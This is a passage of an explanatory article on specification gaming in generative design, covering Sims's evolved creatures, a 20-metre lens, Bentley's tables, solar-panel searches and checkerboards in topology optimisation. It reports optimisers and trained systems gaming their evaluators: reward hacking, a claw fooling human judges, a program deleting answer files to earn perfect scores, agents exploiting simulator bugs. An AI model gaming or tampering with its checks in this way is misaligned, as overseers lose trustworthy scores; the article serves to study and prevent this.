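# Specification gaming in generative design: shapes and images that meet their targets and miss the intent

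## Targets, scores and degenerate outputs

A generative design system is a program that produces many candidate shapes or images and keeps those that score well on a stated target. Engineers use such systems to explore designs for car parts, aircraft structures and buildings. Companies that make image generators use the same principle to get their models to produce pictures that people like. *Deep Generative Design* (2019) describes the engineering version, in which software generates options that meet a structural requirement, a designer studies them and picks one, and a 3D printer makes it.

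Sometimes the highest-scoring design is one nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes a program for designing optical systems that returned a lens more than 20 metres thick. This is called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses the outcome its designer intended. In design work, specification gaming produces degenerate outputs, which are shapes or images that score well on the stated target but are useless, trivial or physically impossible. The procedure needs no cunning to produce them, because it has access to the score but not to the intention behind it.

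### The loop

Every system of this kind runs a loop in which a generator proposes candidates, an evaluator scores them, and a selection or training step makes high-scoring candidates more likely in the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to 67 mathematical problems, many of them geometric. AlphaEvolve's generator is a large language model that rewrites some of the better programs found so far. Its evaluator is fixed code, usually supplied by the user, that runs each new program and returns a score. The programs with the best scores become the parents of the next generation.

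The objective is the number a system must make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that every accepted output must meet, whatever its score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a small geometric example with both. A program proposes a set of centre points, and a checker rejects malformed proposals (the constraint), then computes a radius and returns it as the score (the objective). Nothing else in the loop depends on geometry, so it will also work for bridges or portraits with a different checker.

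The hard part is writing the evaluator, which nearly always measures a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly. The evaluator can be a formula, a simulator, a neural network or a person. Designers care about comfort, elegance or ease of manufacture, and *T-DominO* (2022), a paper on design search with several criteria, says such preferences are often difficult or impossible to define mathematically.

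### Evolution, gradients and rewards

Evolutionary search works like animal breeding. The program starts with a population of random or simple designs, scores each one with an objective called a fitness function, discards most of the poor scorers, and makes altered copies of the rest. The method doesn't require knowing why a design scores well, so it can work with almost any evaluator.

Gradient-based optimisation starts from a single design described by a list of numbers, such as the positions of points on a surface. The program calculates how the score would change if each number rose slightly, moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. This method is much faster than breeding when the evaluator is smooth enough for the calculation.

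In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe this as repeated trial and error to maximise total reward. For an image generator, an action is producing a picture or one step in making it. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Training by reward changes the generator itself, so a flaw in the score can damage everything it makes afterwards, whereas a flawed evolutionary run usually spoils one batch of designs.

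Reward hacking is specification gaming by a trained model, in which the reward rises but the intended quality does not. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits a model learns during training and separately studies exploits that appear once the model is in use.

Developers often have no formula for rewarding qualities such as beauty, so they ask people to compare pairs of outputs and train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model then evaluates outputs in their place. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model reduces varied human judgments to one number, and that a generator can raise this number through surface features that happened to accompany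 approval.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalises the model during training for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It limits how strongly training optimises the reward, but it doesn't fix a bad reward. It also counteracts mode collapse, in which a generator gives nearly the same output to different requests. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that pure reward maximisation inherently tends towards collapse, because if one output has the highest score, the best strategy is to produce only that output.

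A simulation of airflow or stress may take hours, and a search may need thousands of them. Engineers therefore train a surrogate, a fast learned model that predicts the simulator's output, and use it in the search instead.

### A brick turned upside down

In the standard example of specification gaming, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Krakovna and colleagues report that the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. Instead of stacking the bricks, which takes some skill, the arm earned the reward by flipping the red brick over so that its bottom face was on top.

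Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), who ran the experiment, mention the flip only in passing in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They attribute it to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. The two accounts differ only slightly, since in both the score depended on the position of one point on the brick, and turning the brick over raised that point.

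When Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces one. So they added smaller rewards for the earlier steps, giving 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm, and 1 for stacking it. These made the task learnable but also created new loopholes. In one failed version, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have stopped the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

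Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants (the red brick on the blue one), the design specification is the proxy the designer writes down (the height of a face), and the revealed specification is what the system does (flip the brick). According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller design specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. A designer can easily leave out one of these requirements.

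Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. "Law" is a bit strong, since the effect doesn't always occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites formal work in which it depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are compared with extreme values of the real goal.

### An illustration: the one-litre container

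The following case is an invented illustration, small enough to solve by hand. A closed cylindrical container must hold 1,000 cubic centimetres and use as little sheet metal as possible. Call its radius r and its height h, both in centimetres. The volume is a constraint, πr²h = 1000, so choosing r fixes the height at h = 1000/(πr²). The wall has area 2πrh, which simplifies to 2000/r. The base and lid together add 2πr². The objective is therefore

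A(r) = 2πr² + 2000/r.

Widening the container enlarges its base and lid but lets the wall be shorter. The total area A is smallest where its slope is zero, at r³ = 500/π. That gives an ordinary can, as tall as it is wide, with a radius of 5.4 cm, a height of 10.8 cm and about 554 square centimetres of metal.

If the programmer counts only the wall, the objective shrinks to 2000/r, which falls towards zero as r grows and never reaches a minimum. At a radius of 100 cm, the "container" is a dish 0.3 mm deep. It satisfies the volume constraint exactly and scores 20 square centimetres, far better than the can's 369 on the same measure, but its base and lid would take more than 6 square metres of metal, over a hundred times what the can needs.

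Ordinary testing could easily miss the mistake. For radii between 2 and 5 cm, the wall area and the total area fall together, so the faulty score ranks tall, narrow cans in the right order. The two measures disagree only beyond 5.4 cm. At a radius of 10 cm, a gradient method using the full objective would make the container narrower, and the same method using the wall area alone would make it wider. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this pattern as extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the output outside the range where the proxy and the goal agree. A weak search that never left that range would have done no harm, so a better optimiser can make the results of a bad specification worse.

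The effect of an omission depends on which terms remain in the objective. If the programmer forgets only the lid, the best radius and height are both 6.8 cm, a sensible open pot, because the objective still counts the metal in the base, which increases with width. Capping the radius is a cruder remedy because it limits the damage but leaves an objective that favors wider shapes. With a limit of 20 cm, the wall-only search ends at a radius of 20 cm, producing a tray 8 mm deep that needs nearly five times as much metal as the can.

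A held-out evaluator is a second measure, which the search or training never optimised, used to check the first. Here, weighing the finished container would expose the error immediately.

### Where the gap comes from

The container's fault lies in the objective, which omits something the designer cares about. The same is true of the 20-metre lens and of the simulated creatures that scored well for speed by growing tall and falling over. A flawless computer would not have helped, because the evaluator already calculated exactly what was specified, so someone has to change the specification.

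In other cases the stated objective is reasonable, but the evaluator scores some outputs wrongly. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists had vetted their model well, but nobody had considered how it would score physically impossible arrangements. They patched the model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

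Learned evaluators have the same weakness, and their errors are harder to list. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a game-playing program inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The program found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever shooting a fireball, a strategy that would fail in the real game. A surrogate model for airflow or stress can cause the same problem, because a search guided by it tends to favour shapes whose performance it overestimates.

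Human judges make errors too. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched a simulated claw from a single camera position and decided whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

Finally, the output may interfere with the scoring procedure. An evolutionary program for repairing software scored each candidate by comparing its results with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, one candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. Preventing this required keeping the files out of the candidates' reach, rather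 than making the comparison more accurate. A picture or three-dimensional shape is inert data and cannot normally interfere in this way, but a design written as program code can, because the evaluator has to run it.

The boundaries are unclear in practice. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, but call the line between them fuzzy because both help to define the task. Where to start the repair usually depends on whether the output would still win if the evaluator measured the stated objective perfectly and nothing could tamper with it. The shallow dish would still win, but the superimposed atoms would not.

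### Bad results that are not degenerate, and odd ones that work

Some disappointing outputs come from a failed search and are not degenerate. When the robot arm was rewarded only for a finished stack, it learned nothing and scored close to zero, which was an accurate score. It needed a better search or more guidance. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a widely used list of cases, likewise reserves the term for clear hacks and excludes merely suboptimal solutions. The warning sign is a high score on a bad output, or sometimes just a score that is too good. The mathematical project in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) produced apparently perfect scores that came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring, and revising the tests and scoring rules took more time than any other part of the work.

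A strange solution isn't necessarily specification gaming either. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished expert players and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective way to divide it.

Testing an output against its intended purpose often shows whether it is valid. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved a set of rules for routing signals. The set looked too small to work, so the experimenters suspected a fault in the scoring. They tested the rules on every possible input, and the results were always correct. The set could be small because its rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

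An electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved is harder to classify. It distinguished two signals perfectly, as he had asked, but it relied on quirks of one chip and worked only at the temperature of his laboratory. It succeeded as an experiment on what evolution can do with hardware, but a manufacturer who needed ten thousand copies would have to reject it.

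## Evolved creatures, lenses and tables

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, set out to evolve simulated animals that could walk, swim and jump. Each body was made of rectangular blocks connected by joints, which a small neural network controlled. The program evolved the body and network together, so nobody specified how many limbs an animal had or how it used them. Lehman and colleagues rank the results among the most iconic products of digital evolution, but the first attempts on land went badly.

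### Speed without walking

On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to travel further.

Height raised fitness because a taller body travels farther when it falls. Suppose a uniform rod of height h stands upright and topples about its foot without slipping. Its centre starts directly above the foot and ends on the ground h/2 away. If fitness is the distance the centre travels divided by ten seconds, the rod scores h/20 metres per second. A ten-metre rod therefore averages half a metre per second with no muscles, and a twenty-metre rod averages one metre per second. Taller rods take longer to fall, but only in proportion to the square root of their height, so doubling the height doubles the distance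 and lengthens the fall by about 40 percent. Somersaults score higher still, because each further half-turn, end over end, moves the centre by another h.

Falling is also easy to evolve. A mutation that lengthens one block raises the score immediately, but walking needs several joints and a network that moves them in a useful order.

The short trial made the problem worse because a falling creature gains distance only once, while a walker keeps moving. Over 100 seconds, the ten-metre rod would average only 5 centimetres per second, and the walker's speed would not change. But longer trials take more computing time, and a taller rod would recover some of the lost speed. Sims instead made unstable towers collapse before scoring began. The simulator first ran each creature with its muscles switched off and no friction on the ground, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. Because a frictionless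 floor cannot push a body sideways, a collapsing tower's centre of mass dropped straight down and carried no forward speed into the test.

The repair worked well enough for Sims to get the varied walkers and crawlers that made the project famous, but in principle a tower could still get around it. If its base were broad enough to stand unaided, the tower would stay upright through the settling period and could then tip itself over with one push.

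### Two scores for a jump

Peter Krcah later built on Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly produced the jumpers he wanted, which were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a high-scoring tall tower that never moved.

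The arithmetic is much like the rod's. A 15 cm creature has its centre of mass roughly 7.5 cm up, and a 7 cm jump lifts it to about 14.5 cm. A motionless, evenly weighted 30 cm tower already has its centre of mass at 15 cm.

Krcah's second fitness function measured the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A static tower now scored almost nothing because its bottom block stayed where it was. In the new results, some creatures were again extremely tall, but their jumping scores were nearly ten times better than before, which seemed like a breakthrough.

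When he watched them, he saw that each creature had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air. The block that had started lowest was now at the top, so the creature scored roughly the length of its pole without jumping.

The second score failed because it picked one block at the start and followed only that block. A better measure would find the lowest point of the whole body at every instant and record the greatest height that point reaches. A static tower would score zero, and the upturned pole would score little, since its head is at or near the ground while its foot is in the air. Krcah could not have worked out this correction from a table of fitness values. He could tell from the numbers that something had improved enormously, but he had to see the movement to know what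 it was.

### Energy from faulty physics

Even that better measure would have rewarded Sims's jumpers, because they did leave the ground. Some of them evolved to knock the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw the whole creature into the air.

The corner-knocking jumpers depended on a simulator error that gave them extra energy, so they would lose their entire advantage in a correct simulator. The falling towers and upside-down poles would score almost the same under perfect physics, because a real tower also falls over and a real pole with a heavy head can also turn upside down.

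Sims's swimmers had a similar source of free energy. A physics simulator advances in small steps of time. The Euler method, which Sims first used, calculates the forces at the start of each step and treats them as constant until the next. That is nearly true for slow motion. When a part shakes back and forth quickly, the force ought to change during the step, and the method overshoots. The textbook case is a weight on a spring, where every Euler step multiplies the energy by

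1 + (ωΔt)²,

with ω the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains one part in 10,000 per step. If it is 0.1, the gain is one part in 100, so shaking ten times faster yields a hundred times as much free energy per step. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

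Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler case of specification gaming when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator chose a time step to suit each body. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps, so a body's design affected how accurately it was tested. The search then favoured bodies of only a few cells, which got long steps. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them back out. The tiny robots did no work to produce this upward force, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

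Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a creature, and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce sinking. The minimum size constrains the design and would have excluded these robots by itself. The other two changes dealt with the faulty physics, which larger robots might also have evolved to exploit.

William Punch's carbon search, in which all the atoms ended up at a single point, has the same kind of fault. He and his physicist collaborators hoped for something like a buckyball, a low-energy, hollow cage of carbon atoms. When the physicists asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physicists' model had not ruled this out. The reply was fair, since the search had no other source of physics.

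Lehman and colleagues classify the carbon case, like the lens, as a misspecified fitness function, and the swimmers and soft robots as bugs. The carbon case fits either category because the energy model was both the simulator and the fitness function. Dharna and colleagues have the same difficulty classifying an experiment with the video game StarCraft II. Learning programs in charge of armies learned to run out of the area they controlled, so that the game's own competent software would take over and fight for them. Dharna and colleagues list the case as an exploited environment because the researchers repaired the boundary. They write that it would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had penalised the handover instead.

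### A lens that nobody could build

Christian Gagné and colleagues applied evolutionary search to the design of optical systems. An earlier study, using a different optimisation method, had identified two families of designs as probably optimal. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

Nothing in the specification ruled this out. Even if the lens were only 10 cm across, a 20-metre cylinder of glass would weigh about 400 kilograms, and no telescope or camera has room for it. Presumably nobody set a limit on thickness because an optical engineer would never propose such a lens. A maximum thickness or a penalty on the amount of glass looks like an easy fix, though Lehman and colleagues report no second run that tested either. As with the cap on the one-litre container's radius, the search might push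 lenses up to the limit, so the limit has to be a thickness that somebody would be willing to make.

A result that beats a well-studied answer by a factor of two is suspicious, as Krcah's tenfold jump was. Here, anyone who read the lens prescription could see from the thickness that something was wrong.

That kind of inspection can require an expert when the error is less obvious than a 20-metre lens. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard geological criterion based on how the waves align, and the search produced layouts that scored very high and looked like a success to the experimenters. A specialist who examined them saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks and said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them. Very different arrangements of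 rock can return similar echoes, so a high score doesn't show that a layout is plausible.

### A table specified by function

If designers leave out what seems too obvious to mention, specifying a design fully might seem to amount to drawing it. In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*, Bentley (2023) recalls facing this objection in 1993, when he asked a panel of engineering professors to let him evolve solid objects for his doctorate. One professor tapped the table they were sitting at and asked how Bentley could define what a table does without giving the computer the design.

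Bentley answered with three requirements: a table must support objects above the ground, be light enough to move, and not fall over. Each requirement concerns how a shape performs, whatever the shape is, and none mentions legs. His system treated each requirement as a separate module with its own objective. A module could be as simple as a mass calculation or as elaborate as a virtual wind tunnel.

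Starting from random shapes, the system evolved several usable table designs, including the familiar four-legged kind, one with a small heavy base, and one with a flat base and a weight inside it, which Lehman and colleagues compare to a washing machine. Bentley built one of the designs and was still using it as his coffee table in 2023.

This specification worked where Sims's and Krcah's did not, partly because its requirements conflict. Each has a degenerate answer when taken alone. Minimizing weight would eliminate the table, leaving nothing to support objects, and maximizing stability could produce a solid slab too heavy to move. In Krcah's first experiment, by contrast, the score did not penalize extra height. Penalizing weight and testing stability would have made his towers less advantageous, though it would not have defined jumping. It also helps that a table only has to stand still,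 so the checks are close to what its user cares about and there is no movement to simulate incorrectly.

Bentley's method produced at least one odd result. When he evolved an aerodynamic car in a virtual wind tunnel, the system's first attempt at a rear spoiler was a pair of large rabbit ears sticking out of the back. He then fixed every other part of the car in place and ran the search again, which produced a clean spoiler.

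It isn't clear that the ears were specification gaming. Bentley calls them bizarre, but he doesn't report that they performed badly, and they might have scored just as well in a more accurate wind tunnel. The missing requirement may have been that a car should look like a car. His intervention fixed that one design but didn't change the objective, so another run could have produced ears again. He felt at the time that he had cheated, but he later saw such steering as a normal part of design.

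### How much the anecdotes can prove

Most of these cases come from one collection assembled by Lehman and colleagues. They sent a call for stories to mailing lists in the field, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" selection. The researchers involved became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. The video on Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a reel of "bloopers", outtakes in which he discovered unexpected methods of cheating.

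This is good evidence that such failures happen in different laboratories and with different simulators, but it cannot show how often they happen. Nobody counted the runs that went as planned, and the contributors were answering a call for surprises. The ratio of 32 to 90 is not a failure rate either, because both numbers include much besides failures. Two of the collection's four categories cover parallels with biology and valid solutions that exceeded expectations.

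Ordinary papers have the opposite bias. By convention they report only the final, successful experiment, so if someone had to rewrite a score three times, the paper leaves that out. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between intended and actual selection is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners. This is an informed opinion, and they suggest surveying practitioners to study how common surprises are.

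Another weakness of these accounts is that they rely on memory. In the 2018 collection, professional designers tell Bentley that a computer could never invent a table, while in his own later account the sceptics are professors. Both versions may be true, but small details of a story told decades later deserve less trust than the basic mechanism, which a reader can check with a little physics in most of these cases.

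### Recent robots and structures

The more recent collection by Dharna and colleagues has 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented and first-hand, and the same kind of selection. One resembles Sims's problem. Simulated humanoids usually train under a rule that ends the trial when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues removed the rule and searched for a wide variety of gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a value near zero was impossible. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the floor with its feet. Unlike Sims's towers, it kept moving under its own power after the fall. This was a discovery because the researchers wanted variety, though it would have been a failure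 for someone who wanted a walking robot.

The height rule also affects which bodies rank highest. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) compares 100 simulated robot bodies under different versions of the rule and finds that the top bodies change. Its reward is close to Sims's, forward velocity minus a small penalty for effort. A strict cutoff ends the trial when a robot drops low and crawls, while a robot in a trial with no cutoff can keep collecting reward. Neither ranking is wrong, but a designer who uses one to choose the best body is choosing partly by the stopping rule. Trials in this study still begin with a short drop, because each body starts with its lowest point 15 to 25 cm above the floor. A ceiling on torso height, set at 2 metres or more, would cut short a launch like that of Sims's jumpers.

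A score can also hide differences between bodies even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Beyond Task Reward*, Zhang (2026) evolved soft robots together with their controllers and found two walkers whose rewards differed by only 0.2 percent. Zhang then replaced each trained controller with a simple rhythmic wave that had four settings and no sensing. One robot kept walking and scored 5.93, while the other barely moved and scored 2.12. An engineer would want to know this before building either. But a different family of simple controllers reversed the order of the two robots, so the second measure needs care too. Zhang also counts simulator failures, which is rare. In one set of 34,272 evaluations, 142 (about 0.4 percent) ended early because the simulated material became unstable. These were breakdowns, not exploits, but a search that examines thousands of designs has many chances to come across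 an exploit.

Some recent tests block loopholes in advance. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), language models build machines from standard parts in a simulated world called BesiegeField. Each machine settles under gravity before its powered parts switch on, much as in Sims's repair. In the throwing task, a wall surrounds the building area because a machine could otherwise move the boulder a long way by carrying it or letting it roll. During reinforcement learning, a throw earns nothing unless the boulder rises above 3 metres. The score is the boulder's greatest height multiplied by its horizontal distance, so throwing it straight up also earns nothing. The failures the study describes are mostly ordinary design mistakes, such as wheels facing the wrong way and missing supports, rather than exploited loopholes. This is weak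 evidence that the safeguards work, because models that make such basic mistakes are unlikely to find subtle loopholes anyway.

The clearest recent parallel involves solar panels. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to write and revise programs that arrange panels in three dimensions. A simulator traced sunlight through each structure and scored the energy it would collect over one June day in Boston. The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat plate. Some panels in these designs hung in mid-air with no support, where they avoided shading.

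A floating panel can work optically, so this was the same kind of omission as in the thick lens case. A coding agent working with the researchers identified the problem and added a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and follows shared corners to other panels. Any panel it cannot reach adds a heavy penalty. The check shows that the panels are connected, but not that the structure could carry its own weight or survive a storm.

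The next search also produced high scores, this time because of a fault in the simulator. The designs contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels with tiny gaps between them. At that scale the ray tracer failed to register some surfaces as solid, so light passed through one panel and was counted again on the next. Brenner and colleagues patched this too and repeated the search. The gains that remained were much smaller. The best valid design collected roughly 2.3 times as much energy as a flat plate, but only 2.9 percent more than a human-designed open cube from 2012 with the same panel area.

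## Checkerboards in computed load-bearing structures

The ray tracer that let light through solid panels failed only for certain arrangements of parts. Programs that design load-bearing structures have a similar fault, which engineers have analysed since the 1990s. They know which arrangement triggers it, roughly how large the error is, and what drawbacks each repair has.

Topology optimisation is a method for deciding where in a region to put material and where to leave holes. Mirzendehdel and Suresh (2026), in *STORX*, date the field to 1988, when Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi published a way of distributing material within a fixed region. Engineers now use it for mechanical parts, heat sinks and optical devices.

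### Where to put the material

An engineer marks out a region, specifies where the structure is held and where the load pushes, and limits the material, perhaps to half of what would fill the region. The program divides the region into small squares called elements and gives each one a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then searches for the densities that make the structure as stiff as possible.

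The evaluator is a finite element simulation, which calculates how far the corners of the elements, called nodes, move under the load. The objective is the compliance, which is the load multiplied by the movement at the points where it acts. A stiff structure moves little, so a low compliance is good. The full problem is to minimise

C(ρ) = fᵀu, subject to K(ρ)u = f, Σ ρₑvₑ ≤ V\*, and 0 < ρ_min ≤ ρₑ ≤ 1.

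The vector f contains the forces on the nodes, and u contains their displacements. K is the stiffness matrix, which the program assembles from the stiffnesses of all the elements. The volume of element e is vₑ, and V\* is the volume of material allowed. The smallest density, ρ_min, is slightly above zero to keep the equations solvable.

No workshop stocks half-dense steel, so a finished design should contain only solid and empty elements. But a grid of 1,000 elements has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of solid and empty, and methods that work directly on such choices often fail on large problems. Intermediate densities let the program use gradients instead. To discourage them in the final answer, most programs use a rule called SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalisation), which sets an element's stiffness to

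E(ρ) = ρᵖE₀,

where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and p is usually 3. An element at half density then costs half as much material as a solid one but has only (1/2)³, or one eighth, of its stiffness.

Suppose two elements lie side by side under the same pull, and there is enough material to fill only one. If the program spreads the material evenly, the pair has 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 of the stiffness of one solid element. If it fills one element and leaves the other empty, the pair is four times as stiff, equal to one solid element. With p = 1, both choices would give the same stiffness, and the program could leave large areas grey.

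### Solid squares that touch at the corners

When engineers run this procedure without modification, parts of the design often come out as a checkerboard of alternating solid and empty elements. STORX, a set of teaching programs by Mirzendehdel and Suresh, includes the example of an L-shaped bracket with enough material to fill 30 percent of its region. Without a filter, the program produces a checkerboard that nobody could manufacture, and adding a filter removes the pattern. The two designs are compared only visually, without compliance figures.

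The solid squares in a checkerboard meet only at their corners, so a bracket cut from sheet metal in this pattern would fall apart. Engineers once believed that the pattern represented some kind of optimal microstructure, according to *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998). Díaz and Sigmund (1995) then calculated how stiff a checkerboard appears when modelled with four-node elements, and compared this with the same material spread uniformly. They concluded that the simulation overestimates the checkerboard's stiffness.

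In the extreme case where the empty squares have no stiffness, a simulation using four-node elements makes a large checkerboard half as stiff as a solid sheet. Such a simulation computes displacements only at each element's corners and interpolates between them, so the element's edges stay straight. If the checkerboard is stretched evenly, as if it were a solid sheet, each solid element pulls on its corners, with equal and opposite forces at opposite corners. Two solid elements meet diagonally at every interior node, and their forces cancel there, so the even stretch is a valid solution of the simulation's equations. Each solid element stores as much elastic energy as it would in a solid sheet, and half of the elements are solid, so the computed stiffness is half the sheet's.

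The true stiffness of a checkerboard is zero because its solid squares meet only at corners. In the theory of flat elastic sheets, a force through a single point displaces that point without limit. The four-node element cannot represent the severe stretching near the corner, and it treats the shared node as a perfect weld.

Under SIMP with p = 3, uniform material at half density has one eighth of the stiffness of solid material. A checkerboard uses the same amount of material but appears in the simulation to have half the solid stiffness, or four times as much as the uniform material. The penalty was meant to eliminate grey material, but it also increases the checkerboard's advantage, because the checkerboard's elements are all either solid or empty and so are not penalized.

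The error would show up if each square in the same pattern were divided into many smaller elements and the stiffness recalculated, because the computed stiffness would fall. Rerunning the optimisation with smaller squares would not help, because the program could produce a finer checkerboard. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model* and similar mathematical work treat the persistence of checkerboards at finer resolutions as part of the problem.

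*Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) defines a checkerboard as a wild oscillation between neighbouring elements that continues as the element size tends to zero.

Checkerboarding is hard to detect from the score. In *Filters in topology optimization*, Bourdin (2001) designed the same beam on several grids. On a coarse grid of 60 by 20 elements, where his filter was too small to have any effect, the checkerboarded design had a compliance of 223.42. On a grid of 150 by 50, where the filter worked, the compliance was 232.52. The degenerate design thus scored about 4 percent better, and another valid run, on a still finer grid, reached 224.49. Krcah's upside-down poles caused a tenfold jump in score, but an engineer has to look at a picture of the beam to notice the checkerboard.

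### Better elements

The most direct repair is to correct the evaluator by using elements with eight or nine nodes. The extra nodes let the elements' edges bend, so the simulation can represent some of the stretching near a corner. Sigmund and Petersson report that the calculation then takes substantially longer, and that under SIMP the repair works only if the penalty is mild enough. In one example from Díaz and Sigmund, the penalty exponent p had to be below 2.29, while the usual value is 3.

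That limit makes sense if the better elements reduce the checkerboard's false stiffness without eliminating it. Uniform material at half density has a stiffness of (1/2)ᵖ, which is about 0.20 at p = 2.29. If this uniform material is the only alternative, an optimizer would favor a checkerboard with a computed stiffness of about 0.20 only when p is above 2.29. *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation* (Rahmatalla and Swan, 2004) also cites cases of mild checkerboarding with eight-node and nine-node elements.

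Other repairs leave the stiffness calculation unchanged and make the pattern impossible to form. In a honeycomb, any two cells that touch share a whole edge, so solid cells cannot meet only at corners as they do in a checkerboard. *PyHexTop* (2023), a program that uses hexagonal elements, produces no checkerboards even without a filter, although its unfiltered designs still contain thin members and change with the grid.

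Rahmatalla and Swan instead assigned densities to the nodes and interpolated between them, so that density could not jump from one element to the next. This prevented checkerboards, but on a coarse grid of 60 by 10 elements their beam contained layers and islands of material that were hard to interpret as a structure. The layers faded as the grid became finer.

The easiest response is to blur the finished picture until the squares merge into grey or solid areas, but this produces a structure that was never simulated. Sigmund and Petersson advise against blurring because it ignores the underlying problem, and they warn that many commercial programs smooth their output automatically.

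### Designs that grow finer with the grid

Even a perfect simulation would leave a different failure, in which the design changes with the resolution of the grid. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam designed with 600 elements and again with 5,400. The finer grid produces a much more intricate structure with many more thin members, when it should produce the same beam in sharper detail.

This intricate structure really is stiffer, because replacing a few large holes with many small ones generally increases stiffness for the same amount of material. Each finer grid allows smaller holes, so the original problem has no best design. The designs can keep getting finer, approaching a material full of microscopic holes. The specification doesn't account for the difficulty of making thousands of tiny bars, much as the lens specification didn't limit thickness.

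In a milder case, a strip under a straight pull is equally stiff whether it is one thick bar or several thin ones with the same total width. Both designs therefore score the same in the simulation, although a manufacturer would prefer one of them.

Engineers can either accept the perforations and treat them as a composite material, or restrict the designs. The first approach gives the mathematical problem a solution, but usually not one that is easy to build. Perimeter control takes the second approach by limiting the total length of all edges in the structure, including the edges of holes. Mathematicians have proved that this restricted problem has a solution, but engineers must find a suitable limit by experiment, and very thin bars can remain in places as long as the total length is within the limit.

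The perimeter measurement can also be wrong. On a square grid, a straight edge at 45 degrees becomes a staircase, and the usual formula counts every step. Sigmund and Petersson note that the result is √2 times the true length, about 41 percent too long, so the constraint favours edges parallel to the grid. Making the elements smaller does not remove this bias, because the staircase keeps the same total length.

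### Averaging over neighbours

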